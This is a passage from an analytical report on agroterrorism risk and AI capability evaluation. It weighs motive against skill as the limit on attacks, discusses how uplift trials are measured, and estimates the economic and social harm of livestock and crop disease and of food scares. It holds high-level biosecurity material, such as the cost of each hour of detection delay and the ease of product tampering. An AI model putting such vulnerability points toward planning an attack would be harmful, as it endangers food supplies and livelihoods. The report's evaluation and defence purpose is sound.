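If attacks on farming are easy and could cost an enemy billions of dollars, their rarity suggests that something other than skill holds people back. Chalk argues that terrorists avoid such attacks because they want immediate, visible violence, while a livestock disease takes effect slowly and gives the media no single event to cover. He expects agroterrorism to remain at most a secondary tactic, which a group might use to add to the disruption from bombings.

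The pattern of past cases gives this view some support. If skill were the main limit, attacks on livestock should be more common than attacks on people, because they are easier. Yet Chalk's table contains ten poisonings of people and only one deliberate attack on livestock. The comparison is imperfect, because contaminating someone's meal is a much smaller undertaking than starting an epidemic. Still, people willing to use biological agents have mostly targeted humans.

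There are at least three other possible explanations:

- **The barrier is higher than analysts think.** Some people may have wanted to attack farms and given up, or tried and failed without anyone noticing.
- **Few attackers had thought of it.** According to Chalk, even the US Department of Agriculture did not officially discuss terrorism, agriculture and biological weapons together until October 1998.
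- **Some attacks have gone undetected.** Investigators may have mistaken them for natural outbreaks.

Lack of awareness was a better explanation in 1998 than it is now. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress, newspapers and researchers discussed agroterrorism publicly. Dean Olson, writing in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin in 2012, described agricultural documents found at al-Qaeda sites in Afghanistan, so at least one major terrorist group knew of the possibility. Al-Qaeda had also said it wanted to damage the American economy. It did not go on to attack farms, perhaps because it preferred other methods, lacked the skill or lost the opportunity when American forces drove it from its bases.

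Motives can also change. Chalk thinks that disease could appeal to people who want to extort money or profit from an attack, partly because the government might prefer to negotiate. A state might see it as a way to damage a rival's economy without starting a war. The historical lack of motive therefore supports using a low N today, but N may not stay low.

If motive is the main limit on attacks, deterrence matters a great deal. *Agricultural Security Considerations for the U.S. Corn Belt*, a RAND study by Hoard, Williams and Luckey (2026), covers risks to crops in the Midwestern region that grows much of the country's maize, including deliberate attacks, natural diseases, pests, drought and disrupted supply chains. One of its five main conclusions is that stronger deterrence could make attacks by foreign or domestic attackers less likely.

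One of their ten recommendations is to invest in attribution, which means finding out who was responsible for an attack. The recommendation follows from the difficulty of telling an attack from a natural outbreak. The threat of punishment does little to deter attackers who expect investigators to blame the weather or an infected shipment.

Hoard and colleagues' other conclusions are about detecting diseases early, stopping them at the border, containing them and recovering. Most of these measures would help against natural outbreaks too, so their value does not depend on whether motive or skill explains the lack of attacks. The recommendations include using AI defensively, to improve screening at border crossings and other import locations.

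### What this means for AI uplift

To see why the explanation matters, suppose that 10,000 people have a violent grievance and that, over several decades, one of them succeeds in attacking livestock. Perhaps many were willing to attack but almost none had the skill, or perhaps very few were willing and half of them had the skill.

| | Skill is the limit | Motive is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| People willing to attack livestock | 1,000 | 2 |
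| Share of them who would succeed without AI | 0.1% | 50% |
| Successful attacks without AI | 1 | 1 |
| If AI doubled the success rate | 2 | 2 |
| If AI made every willing person succeed | 1,000 | 2 |

Both columns have the same number of past attacks, so that number cannot show which explanation is correct. A modest improvement in skill also doubles the number of attacks in both. The columns differ in the largest increase AI could cause. If *s* is the share of willing people who would succeed without AI, better skills can multiply the number of successes by at most 1/*s*. In the example, AI could multiply attacks by at most 1,000 if skill is the limit, and by at most 2 if motive is.

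The claim that agroterrorism is easy is therefore a good reason to improve veterinary services and border inspections. It only partly supports testing AI systems on agroterrorism, because a language model can do less to simplify an attack that is already easy.

When people can already do much of an agricultural task without a model, the uplift ratio can understate the model's effect. Anthropic has used a ratio of 2 as a warning level. If participants with only the internet earned 60% of the marks, even a perfect score with the model would give a ratio of only about 1.7. The trial could never reach the warning level, although the model might have enabled many more people to succeed. Reporting the difference in percentage points alongside the ratio would avoid this problem.

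If motive is the limit, AI could still increase the risk in two ways that a test of skill would miss. It could increase N by suggesting agriculture as a target to somebody who had never considered it, or by persuading a hesitant person that a plan would work. A test that includes the choice of target, such as Ackerman and colleagues' framework, is better suited to finding this than a laboratory quiz. AI could also increase H, which is Mackelprang and Friedman's concern about well-trained attackers and modified crop diseases. In that case, the low skill barrier for existing diseases offers little reassurance, because the attacker would be attempting something much harder.

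If lack of skill is what limits attacks, the case for testing is much more like the case for human pathogens, and developers would need to know whether a model helps novices with the steps where they usually fail.

An uplift trial on harmless agricultural proxy tasks could help distinguish between the explanations, even if the AI system made no difference. The group with only internet access would provide an estimate of how hard such tasks are for ordinary people, which the threat assessments have never had. If that group did well, the result would support both the low-skill view and the idea that motive has kept the number of attacks down. If most of the group failed, analysts would have to take seriously the possibility that farms have been safe partly because attacking them is harder than it appears.

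## Measuring the economic loss from animal and plant disease

A farm disease usually costs much more than the value of the animals or crops it destroys. In the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, payments for slaughtered animals made up about a sixth of the recorded loss, and tourism lost more than farming did. An estimate of H, the harm per successful attack, therefore depends heavily on whose losses an analyst includes. It also depends on whether the analyst subtracts gains, such as those of farmers with healthy herds who can charge more.

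### The parts of the loss

The losses fall into five groups:

- animals or crops destroyed, either by the disease or by officials trying to stop it
- control costs, such as inspections, vaccines, disposal and disinfection
- lost production, for example while a farm stands empty before restocking
- lost exports
- losses in other sectors, from feed suppliers and abattoirs to hotels

Many of these costs fall on farms that never have a case. New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, returned to the United States in June 2026. By late November it had infested 191 animals in three states, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). Texas had restricted animal movements in parts of 45 counties. Owners there need an inspection and official permission to move even a healthy animal out of an infested zone.

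Adding up each group's losses can count the same loss twice. The price of a dairy cow already reflects the milk that buyers expect from it, so an analyst who adds the value of a dead cow's future milk to its price overstates the loss. Adding compensation to the farmer's full loss also counts money twice, so an analyst should count either the full loss or the payment plus whatever it did not cover.

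### How one case can close export markets

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) keeps official lists of countries and zones that are free of certain diseases. The first list, in 1996, covered foot-and-mouth disease. A country can be free "where vaccination is not practised" or free "where vaccination is practised", and importers in many valuable markets buy only from places with free status.

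A confirmed outbreak suspends a country's disease-free status. WOAH does not ban trade itself, but governments that require free status stop imports at once. One case is enough because importers can't assume it is the only one. When British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on 20 February 2001, the virus had already infected at least 57 farms.

The minimum wait to recover official status as free of foot-and-mouth disease (FMD) depends on how a country fights the outbreak (Popovic, 2025, *Recovery of official FMD-free status*). A country that was free without vaccination can apply three months after disposing of the last animal killed if it slaughters infected herds and does not vaccinate. If it uses emergency vaccination, the three months start only after it has slaughtered all the vaccinated animals. Keeping those animals alive extends the wait to six months, partly because vaccinated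 animals can carry the virus without showing signs of disease. The wait can be 12 months for a country that was free with vaccination and does not slaughter infected herds. After two years of suspension, a country loses its status and has to apply from the beginning.

A government can limit the damage by drawing a containment zone around all the linked cases. The rest of the country can then regain its disease-free status early, usually after 28 days without a new case. The government must show that it can trace animals and stop them from crossing the boundary, and a case outside the zone suspends that status again.

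Recovery often takes longer than the minimum. *Analysis of suspensions and recoveries* (2022), a study by researchers mostly at WOAH, examined 45 suspensions between 1996 and 2020. The median time before a country or zone applied to recover its status was six months if it slaughtered infected herds and either didn't vaccinate or later removed the vaccinated animals. It was 21 months if the vaccinated animals stayed alive. High-income countries took a median of six months, and lower-middle-income countries took 26. Vaccination policy may not explain the whole gap between six and 21 months, because the countries also differed in other ways, such as the quality of their veterinary services.

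Even a small outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease (FMD) can be expensive, because the country can lose its FMD-free status. Ireland had a single infected farm in 2001. It lost its free status in March and regained it in September, along with France and the Netherlands, according to FoodNavigator's *FMD-free status for 3 European countries* (2001). Taiwan's much larger 1997 epidemic cost more than $1 billion in lost trade alone. NSPC Batten, the National Security Policy Center's review, adds that Taiwan's pork exports have never recovered.

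Importing countries can also block trade without an official list. WOAH grants no free status for screwworm, but in November 2024 the United States stopped all imports of Mexican cattle after one infested cow turned up near Mexico's border with Guatemala. The Texas Tribune's *Mexican cattle banned from Texas due to screwworm threat* reports that Texas ranchers and the state's agriculture commissioner considered the ban a bigger problem than the parasite.

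### The British epidemic of 2001

The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) gives the fullest public account of the costs. The disease infected more than 2,000 premises over 32 weeks. Officials and farmers slaughtered over six million animals, more than four million of them to control the disease. They killed the other two million or so for welfare reasons, often because movement bans had left the animals without food or space.

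| Loss | £ million |
|---|---|
| Compensation to farmers | 1,158 |
| Payments for animals slaughtered for welfare reasons | 211 |
| Haulage, disposal and building work | 375 |
| Cleansing and disinfecting | 304 |
| Support for affected businesses | 282 |
| Staff, administration and other public costs | 700 |
| Farming, food industry and farm suppliers, after compensation | 610 |
| Tourism and its suppliers | 4,500 to 5,400 |

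The first six rows are public spending and come to just over £3 billion. With the private losses, the total is between £8 billion and £9 billion. This total probably includes some double counting, because part of the support went to businesses whose losses also appear in the last row.

Few of those tourism businesses had anything to do with livestock. Local authorities closed footpaths across the country, and pictures of burning carcasses put visitors off. Overseas holiday visits fell by about 15% between March and May, though the Treasury attributed at most half of the year's decline in overseas visitors to the disease. Public Finance's *MPs slam Defras handling of foot and mouth* reports that a parliamentary committee later said the government should not have allowed blanket closures for so long. Part of H therefore came from the response rather than the virus, and the same virus might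 cost much less in a country that kept its footpaths open.

The Treasury's own estimate of the net effect was far lower, at less than 0.2% of gross domestic product (GDP), or under £2 billion. Many people who cancelled a farm holiday spent the money at the coast or in a market town, so it simply moved from one British business to another. The country lost money when foreigners stayed away, Britons went abroad instead, or meat exports stopped.

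But GDP is an imperfect measure of harm because it counts what an economy produces in a given period. The death of a breeding herd lowers GDP only as the missing animals reduce later output, while paying a contractor to burn the carcasses raises it. The £2 billion and £8 billion figures measure different things, so neither is simply a correction of the other.

The 2001 epidemic would probably have met the $1 billion property-damage threshold in California's AI safety law, because compensation to farmers alone came to about $1.7 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

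The table does not include distress among farmers. The National Audit Office mentions official concern about mental health, £250,000 for research in North Cumbria and £50,000 for counselling in Scotland, but gives no findings. Mort and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2005) later studied 54 people in Cumbria who kept weekly diaries for 18 months. The diarists described distress, a sense of bereavement and fear of another disaster. The study can't show how common these reactions were across Britain, because it followed a small group in the worst-affected county.

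### Gross loss and net loss

A small invented market illustrates the difference between the Treasury's estimate and the larger total. A hundred farms each sell 100 tonnes of beef a year at $5,000 a tonne, with no imports or exports. Disease wipes out a year's production on ten farms after they have paid their costs. Supply falls from 10,000 tonnes to 9,000, and the price rises to $5,500 a tonne.

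| Group | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten infected farms | −$5.00 million |
| Ninety healthy farms | +$4.50 million |
| Consumers | −$4.75 million |
| Net change | −$5.25 million |

The healthy farms sell 9,000 tonnes at $500 more per tonne, so they gain $4.5 million, which consumers pay. Consumers also lose about $250,000 in benefit from the 1,000 tonnes they no longer buy, assuming they valued those tonnes at an average of $250 per tonne (half the price rise) above the old price.

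Three figures for the loss are correct, depending on whose gains and losses are counted. The gross loss, which leaves out gains, is $9.75 million. The net welfare loss, which subtracts the healthy farms' gain, is $5.25 million. A farming organisation that counted only its members would find a loss of $500,000, because the healthy farms' gain almost cancels out the infected farms' loss.

An export ban can instead lower domestic prices, because meat meant for foreign buyers is sold at home. In the $3 billion livestock epidemic, the $500 million that farmers lost through lower domestic prices was mostly a gain for their customers, so a net estimate would leave most of it out. Foreign competitors who take over the lost orders also gain, so the loss to the world is smaller than the loss to the exporting country.

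### The corn blight of 1970

Southern corn leaf blight shows the same effect on a national scale. In 1970 a single genetic strain dominated commercial maize, and the disease destroyed 15% of the North American crop, according to RAND. If the United States lost the same share, the lost grain would have been worth about $850 million at the previous year's price.

Yet maize growers as a group lost little or nothing in revenue. According to US Department of Agriculture (USDA) statistics, the American harvest fell from about 4.7 billion bushels in 1969 to 4.15 billion in 1970, but the average farm price rose from about $1.16 a bushel to $1.33, so the crop's total value rose slightly, from roughly $5.4 billion to $5.5 billion. Farmers with badly infected fields still lost heavily, and livestock producers paid more for feed, while farmers with healthy fields did well. The blight does not explain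 the whole price rise, because other factors, such as the amount of grain in storage, also affected the price.

The loss was mostly in production, whereas the largest losses from an animal disease are often in trade and tourism. It was also brief. Seed companies switched to other strains, and American farmers harvested a record crop in 1971. An estimate based on foot-and-mouth disease, where a country's disease-free status is suspended and other countries close their borders to its exports, would be a poor guide to this kind of loss.

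### Why estimates for a US foot-and-mouth outbreak differ

The United States has not had foot-and-mouth disease since 1929, so estimates of what an outbreak would cost come from models. Most combine a simulation of how the disease spreads with a model of agricultural markets. Estimates in four of the best-known studies range from about $2 billion to nearly $200 billion.

| Study | Outbreak | What the figure covers | Estimate |
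|---|---|---|---|
| Paarlberg, Lee and Seitzinger (2002) | Similar to Britain's in 2001 | Lost farm income | $14 billion |
| Paarlberg and colleagues (2008) | Small, with relatively few animals destroyed | Losses to livestock businesses over four years | $2.8 billion to $4.1 billion |
| Carpenter and colleagues (2011) | Begins in California | National welfare loss in agriculture | $2.3 billion to $69 billion |
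| Schroeder and colleagues (2015) | Begins in the Midwest | Losses to producers and consumers | $56 billion to $188 billion |

The studies differ in several ways at once and use dollars from different years, so it is hard to tell from comparing them which assumption matters most. The ranges within the last two studies are more informative.

Carpenter and colleagues varied how long the disease spread before anyone detected it. The loss was 30 times as large with a 22-day delay (the high figure) as with a 7-day delay (the low figure). Each extra hour of delay cost about $185 million on average, and about $565 million by day 21, when many more herds were infected. Faster diagnosis could therefore reduce H more than any plausible improvement in the clean-up.

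Schroeder and colleagues compared emergency vaccination strategies. Without vaccination, the median loss to producers and consumers was $188 billion, and the government spent another $11 billion. The most effective strategy reduced the loss to $56 billion and government spending to $1.1 billion. Vaccination may not save money in a small outbreak, because slaughter alone may stop the disease quickly and keeping vaccinated animals alive would lengthen the trade ban. In a large outbreak, the benefit of ending the epidemic sooner can outweigh the longer wait for disease-free status.

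Trade also explains how a small outbreak can cost billions. NSPC Batten notes that most of the loss in the 2008 study came from closed export markets. Assuming that importers would accept a containment zone after a month would give a much lower figure than assuming a year-long national ban. Importing governments decide the scope and length of a ban partly for political reasons, so a model of how the virus spreads cannot predict them.

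The studies also measure different losses. A figure for farm income leaves out consumers, and a net welfare figure subtracts some people's gains from other people's losses. None of these four counts tourism the way the British government did. Estimated losses to farmers are also larger when a model assumes that shoppers will avoid meat.

The highest estimate, Schroeder and colleagues' worst case, is about $199 billion including government spending. OpenAI's threshold for severe economic harm, taken at its lowest literal value, is $200 billion, and adjusting the estimate for inflation since 2015 would put it above that. By this measure, a livestock epidemic could reach the threshold without any human deaths, but only in the most expensive scenario of one study. The same study's estimate for a scenario with vaccination is far below the threshold.

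### Screwworm in Texas

The screwworm outbreak of 2026 provides a test of estimates made in advance. In January 2025 the department published USDA's *Historical Economic Impact Estimates of New World Screwworm in the United States*. It started from a Texas outbreak in 1976 that infested about 1.5 million cattle and 330,000 sheep and goats, and adjusted the cost per case for inflation:

(1,488,256 cattle × $452.14) + (332,600 sheep and goats × $179.61) ≈ $732 million

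This is the estimated annual cost to Texas producers, including dead animals, medicine and the labour of inspecting herds. Adding the effects on other businesses raises the estimate to $1.8 billion for the state's economy. The department acknowledges that farming and veterinary practice have changed a great deal since 1976. Texas also now has about 12 million cattle, up from 7.2 million. With today's herds and the 1976 infestation rates, the same calculation would put producers' losses at about $1.1 billion.

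Other estimates cover different areas and industries. According to CNN's *What screwworm means for your beef prices* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that a full outbreak across the Southwest would cost $3 billion. NBC Los Angeles' *'It's really bad'* reports Texas A&M AgriLife's estimate of more than $11 billion a year, which includes visitors' spending on deer hunting. As in Britain, including tourism greatly increases the total.

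The 191 infestations confirmed so far in the current outbreak are about one ten-thousandth of the 1976 number, although the 1976 figure was an estimate for a whole year and the current count includes only confirmed cases. In late June, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the financial impact was still unknown. Multiplying the department's cost per cow by 191 gives less than $90,000, which is obviously too low.

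Much of the spending goes toward preventing further cases. The government is building an estimated $600 million plant in Texas to breed sterile flies, which mate with wild ones and leave no offspring. Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) reports that ranchers with no cases are also paying for drugs and extra monitoring. A loss formula based on the number of sick animals would leave out the cost of the plant, though an analyst shouldn't charge all of it to 2026 because the plant should remain useful for years.

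High beef prices are also weak evidence of what screwworm has cost. The Dallas Fed reports in *Ranchers herd it all as fewer cattle pressure beef prices; screwworm lurks* (Dixon and Yousuf, 2026) that prices had already risen 57% since 2020 before the first Texas case. *No fat to trim* (Cobler and Lozano Carver, 2026) reports that drought, wildfire and tariffs were already hurting the industry, and the national herd was the smallest in 75 years. The ban on Mexican cattle added to the pressure. It hurt Texas feedlots that relied on those animals but helped ranchers with young cattle to sell. An estimate of the outbreak's effect has to separate it from what drought and the other problems would have caused anyway.

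### Who bears the loss

A national total can hide severe losses for a few people. The Treasury estimated that the British epidemic cost less than 0.2% of GDP, but farmers lost the equivalent of a fifth of their annual income even after compensation. Rural hotels and guest houses in Cumbria and Devon suffered, while some seaside towns gained visitors.

The severity of a loss also depends on the size of the economy. A $3 billion loss is 0.01% of national income in a $30 trillion economy and 10% in a $30 billion one. The smaller country may also have fewer vets, less money for compensation and a longer wait to regain disease-free status. Under a fixed dollar limit, the two losses count as equal, although the second could cause a recession.

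Higher food prices spread the loss to people who don't farm. If food prices rise by 20% and families buy the same food as before, a family that spends a tenth of its income on food loses 2% of that income, while one that spends half loses 10%. Poor farmers who grow more than they eat may benefit from the higher prices if their own crops survive.

A plant disease that cannot infect people can still kill them by destroying a staple crop. Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845 and destroyed much of the crop on which the poorest people lived. About a million of the country's roughly 8.5 million people died of hunger and the illnesses that came with it. The 1970 maize blight in the United States caused no famine because most American maize fed livestock, the country had grain in storage, and people could afford other food.

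The number of deaths depends on more than the amount of food lost. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people starve when they can no longer grow, buy or otherwise obtain food, which can happen even when the total supply is not unusually low. His main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. He blamed wartime inflation, which made rice too expensive for rural labourers. The plant pathologist S. Y. Padmanabhan had earlier blamed a rice disease for the famine. Both could have contributed, since a poor harvest is much more dangerous when prices are already rising.

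An evaluator who assigns zero deaths to every attack on crops is therefore assuming something about the country as well as the disease. To estimate H in deaths, the evaluator needs to know how much of people's diet comes from the crop, how much food is in storage, whether the country can import more, and whether the poorest households could afford it.

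## Measuring loss of confidence and social disruption

Food scares have cost producers hundreds of millions of dollars even when few people, or none, fell ill. However, most of the evidence for a loss of confidence is lower sales and disrupted trade, which estimates of economic loss already include. Official scoring systems try to rate some of the other effects, such as public outrage, but much less precisely than deaths or money. The best-known scares also required no skill in biology, so a biological capability evaluation could not detect whether an AI system would help someone cause one.

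### What people stop trusting

Loss of confidence can mean that people stop trusting food, markets or the government. Analysts can observe the effects of each, but other causes can produce the same effects.

| What suffers | What analysts can observe | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in food | Sales compared with the same weeks in earlier years; surveys | Official sales bans, price changes |
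| Trust in markets | Prices, cancelled orders, the exchange rate | Closed borders, wider financial news |
| Trust in government | Surveys; whether people follow official advice | Unrelated politics |
| Daily life | Absence from work, panic buying, unrest | Illness, strikes, movement controls |

Mad cow disease (BSE) shows that a single measure can mislead. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. According to a study the consultancy DTZ Pieda did for the government, sales of beef products in Britain fell by 40% almost immediately. Shoppers had clearly lost confidence in beef.

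After Canada announced its case in 2003, farm prices for beef fell by a similar proportion, yet Canadians ate slightly more beef that year than the year before. Prices fell mainly because the United States and other importers closed their borders to Canadian beef. An analyst who used the price to measure public fear would have wrongly concluded that fear had led Canadians to eat less beef.

The British case also damaged trust in government, which sales figures do not measure. A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that officials had not lied about BSE, but that their campaign to reassure people had been a mistake. When the government announced in 1996 that BSE had probably spread to people, the public felt betrayed and became less willing to believe the government about risk.

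### Mercury in Israeli oranges

In early 1978, five Dutch children fell ill after eating Israeli oranges that contained small amounts of mercury. All five were recovering when the Jewish Telegraphic Agency published *Palestinian Terrorists Inject Mercury into Israeli Oranges*. Letters to 18 European countries had threatened to hurt Israel's economy by sabotaging its exports, and a Palestinian group claimed responsibility.

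RAND reports that European imports of Israeli oranges fell by 40%. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's 1978 news report *Japan Returns Oranges Without Inspection Israeli Officials Angry* put the fall in sales to Europe at 33% and said sales were already returning to normal. Israeli officials estimated the loss at $30 million.

The effect over the whole season was far smaller. The volume of citrus exports fell by 3.8% in 1977/78, according to *Agriculture*, a chapter of the Bank of Israel's annual report for 1978. The bank blames the fall mainly on the scare, but exports had also fallen by 1.8% the year before, so they might have declined somewhat anyway.

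Both the large and the small figures can be right, because they cover different periods. For example, if sales fell by 33% for three weeks of a 26-week season, the season's total would be 3.8% lower. Applying the 40% figure to a full year of exports would overstate the loss about tenfold.

Even the short-term fall reflects more than fear, because West Germany's health ministry banned the sale of Israeli citrus while it investigated. German shoppers could not have bought the fruit even if they trusted it.

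Evidence from Britain was mixed. Within about a week of the first discoveries, Israel's citrus board said that British sales seemed normal, with 250,000 boxes sold in four days, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Poison Orange Found in Britain*. But the chairman of the Israeli parliament's economic committee soon reported a considerable drop in British orders, according to the agency's *Israel Stands to Lose Between $20 Million to $30 Million*. Shops may have kept selling the fruit they had while ordering less, and the board had an obvious interest in sounding calm.

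### Cyanide in Chilean grapes

The Chilean case of March 1989 is more doubtful because nobody has settled whether an attack took place. After anonymous callers told the US embassy in Santiago that exported fruit contained cyanide, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found traces of it in two grapes in Philadelphia, too little to make anyone seriously ill. The FDA held Chilean fruit at the ports and warned people not to eat it, but found no more cyanide, and nobody fell ill. RAND, which treats the poisoning as fact, puts the cost to Chilean agriculture at $330 million.

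Chilean growers and exporters argued that the FDA's laboratory had made a mistake. Some scientists doubted that cyanide injected in Chile would have remained in the grapes until they reached Philadelphia. The US General Accounting Office reviewed the episode in 1990 and concluded that the FDA had acted on sound evidence. When growers sued for compensation, American courts dismissed their claims because the law protects officials who make discretionary decisions. The courts therefore never decided whether the grapes had contained cyanide.

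The $330 million is still evidence of what an import suspension can cost, but it is weak evidence of what an attacker can achieve, since there may have been no attacker apart from the callers. It is also a poor measure of how American shoppers reacted, because they could hardly buy Chilean grapes while the FDA was holding them.

### A foot-and-mouth hoax in New Zealand

In May 2005, New Zealand's prime minister received a letter claiming that somebody had released foot-and-mouth disease on Waiheke Island, near Auckland. Officials restricted the movement of livestock off the island and inspected the animals repeatedly over the following weeks. They found no disease and concluded that the letter was a hoax.

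The New Zealand dollar fell briefly when the news broke, but trade largely continued. The main costs were inspections and the restrictions on the island's farmers. An analyst who measured only meat exports would have found almost no effect, although the letter had caused a national alert.

The three cases of deliberate threats differ in who reacted. In 1978 shoppers stopped buying the fruit and regulators stopped its sale, in 1989 regulators caused most of the damage, and in 2005 buyers mostly waited for inspection results. The official response can therefore affect the size of the loss as much as the attacker's actions do, as it did when Britain closed its footpaths in 2001.

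### Scoring consequences with CARVER + Shock

US agencies have used a method called CARVER + Shock to decide which parts of the food supply most need protection. The FDA's *CARVER + Shock Primer* (2009) describes how a team of experts gives each part seven scores from 1 to 10 and adds them up. Three of the scores deal with the size of the consequences:

- **Criticality** rates deaths or economic loss.
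- **Effect** rates the share of a system's production that an attack on a single facility would damage.
- **Shock** combines deaths, national economic loss and psychological impact.

The table shows the bands for criticality and effect. Shock uses the same bands for deaths and money, except that its lowest band allows up to nine deaths.

| Score | Deaths | Economic loss | Production affected |
|---|---|---|---|
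| 9–10 | Over 10,000 | Over $100 billion | Over 50% |
| 7–8 | 1,000–10,000 | $10 billion–$100 billion | 25–50% |
| 5–6 | 100–1,000 | $1 billion–$10 billion | 10–25% |
| 3–4 | Under 100 | $100 million–$1 billion | 1–10% |
| 1–2 | None | Under $100 million | Under 1% |

Under these criteria, the score for the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, a natural outbreak of livestock disease, depends on whether the loss is measured gross or net. The recorded gross loss of £8 billion to £9 billion, about $12 billion to $13 billion at the time, gives a criticality score of 7–8. The Treasury's net estimate of under £2 billion, or just under $3 billion, gives 5–6, which is one band lower.

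The Effect criterion is harder to apply. One infected farm held far less than 1% of Britain's livestock, which gives a score of 1–2. But the disease spread, and the country lost more than six million animals, roughly a tenth of its cattle, sheep and pigs. Counting all these losses would put the score near the boundary between 3–4 and 5–6. The criterion suits poison in a factory better than a contagious disease because it covers only the facility where the attack takes place.

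For shock, the economic loss suggests a score of 7–8, while the absence of human deaths suggests 1–2. The FDA provides no rule for combining the two, so the experts would have to agree on a score. They would also have to judge whether British farming has symbolic importance.

The psychological part of shock depends on the number of deaths, the target's symbolic importance, and whether the victims include vulnerable groups such as children or elderly people. These factors give reason to expect distress but don't measure it. None of them would reflect how people felt about seeing piles of burning carcasses on television, unless the experts treated the animals as symbolic. The FDA acknowledges that an attack can cause great psychological or economic damage without mass casualties, but it designed the scales on the assumption that terrorists want to kill large numbers of people.

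### How the UK National Risk Register rates impact

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, covers a much wider range of emergencies. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials rate each scenario's impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), considering seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment.

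The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives example scales for deaths, casualties and cost. The bands for deaths and cost were as follows:

| Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

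The moderate level, at least, seems unchanged in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the level's limits as 200 deaths, 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

On the economic scale, the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic scores 4 on either its gross loss or its net loss of just under £2 billion, because both are in the billions. In the 2025 register, a major foot-and-mouth outbreak has an overall impact of 4, as does an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease among people. African swine fever scores 3, and the plant pest *Xylella fastidiosa* scores 1. A disease can therefore receive a high rating without infecting people, but not every farm disease does.

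The behavioural dimension comes closest to loss of confidence. The UK government describes it as changes in people's behaviour or levels of public outrage. Older internal guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), divides it into public perception and public outrage and scores each from 0 to 5 for scope, scale and duration. The UK government's earlier *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* included "loss of confidence" under psychological impact, along with anxiety and outrage.

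The 2025 register's published examples include no scale for outrage, and each emergency receives only one overall impact score. Outsiders can't tell how much of foot-and-mouth disease's score of 4 comes from its financial cost and how much, if any, comes from the expected public reaction. Behavioural scientists review the assessments, which may make the scores more consistent, but nobody outside government can check the scores against a past outbreak.

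### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose a scare reduces beef sales by $100 million. An analyst records the loss in the economic estimate, then adds another $100 million for lost confidence, citing the same fall in sales as proof. The total is twice what producers lost in sales. This double counting is also a problem when analysts add points instead of dollars, although it is harder to notice.

CARVER + Shock can count the same harm twice, because deaths and economic loss affect both criticality and shock. If the estimated loss rises from $5 billion to $50 billion, criticality rises by two points. Experts who follow the economic band for shock would add another two points there, so the total would rise by four.

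The UK register separates the dimensions more clearly. It counts lost working hours under economic damage, disruption to food supplies under essential services, and pressure on the police under security. But the dimensions still overlap somewhat, since shoppers who stop buying beef change their behaviour and cause an economic loss at the same time.

Excluding effects counted elsewhere leaves a narrower kind of harm. Some people keep buying a food but worry about it. Others may stop believing official advice and ignore it in the next emergency, as could have happened after BSE. Sales figures do not show these effects, which may not cost anyone money until much later.

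Surveys are the most direct way to measure loss of confidence and social disruption, as long as someone asked the same questions before the scare. If 60% of people trust food inspectors after an outbreak, analysts need to know whether the figure was 80% or 62% beforehand. The British government already runs a suitable kind of survey. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) reports the second round of a nationally representative study designed partly to track trends. The study covers how people see and prepare for emergencies, so measuring trust in food would require additional questions.

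Until such figures exist, the safest approach is to include lost sales and trade in the economic estimate and to report loss of confidence as a separate harm only where there is separate evidence for it. This will probably understate the harm, but it avoids counting the same losses twice.

### Scares that need no biological skill

A more serious problem for AI evaluators is that someone can cause a scare without knowing any biology. The New Zealand hoaxer needed only a threatening letter, which most people can write without help, and the people who threatened Israeli and Chilean fruit used or claimed to have used chemicals. A virology test measures whether a model can help with laboratory work, so it can't measure whether the model would help somebody frighten the public.

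RAND cites the orange and grape cases as evidence that agricultural sabotage needs little sophistication. That is true of product tampering, but poisoned fruit does not infect other fruit. NSPC Batten reports an objection by Pate and Cameron that tampering and the introduction of a disease are too different to serve as evidence for each other. The ease of poisoning fruit and the money lost afterwards are therefore not good guides to a biological attack on farming.

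AI could still make scares more common or more convincing. NSPC Batten names AI-fuelled misinformation about food security and the use of AI in synthetic biology as the two most pressing concerns in the field. Testing for this misinformation risk would require an evaluation of persuasion or deception, and a model could do well on that evaluation with almost no knowledge of animal disease.

One reply is that a threat is more frightening when the person making it could carry it out. Officials do consider capability. For malicious risks, the UK government weighs an attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. In 1978, a Dutch health ministry spokesman said the people behind the letters apparently "meant business", but only after children had eaten the fruit. An extortionist who could prove possession of a dangerous pathogen would be much harder to dismiss than an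 anonymous caller. If an AI system helped someone gain the ability to carry out a threat, the threat would be more credible, and a biological capability evaluation could detect that help.

A threat can cause a scare without real ability behind it. The Waiheke letter had none and still led to weeks of inspections, because officials could not safely ignore it when waiting for proof might have allowed a real disease to spread. The reply is right about threats backed by real ability. Such ability would probably make a scare last longer and cost more.

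The ability that makes a biological threat credible is largely the same ability needed for an attack. A test that covers the relevant animal or plant diseases would therefore already measure that ability, so evaluators would not need a second biology test for scares. They could include the disruption from credible threats when estimating H, the harm per success, and leave hoaxes to tests of deception.

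## Combining deaths, money and disruption in one assessment

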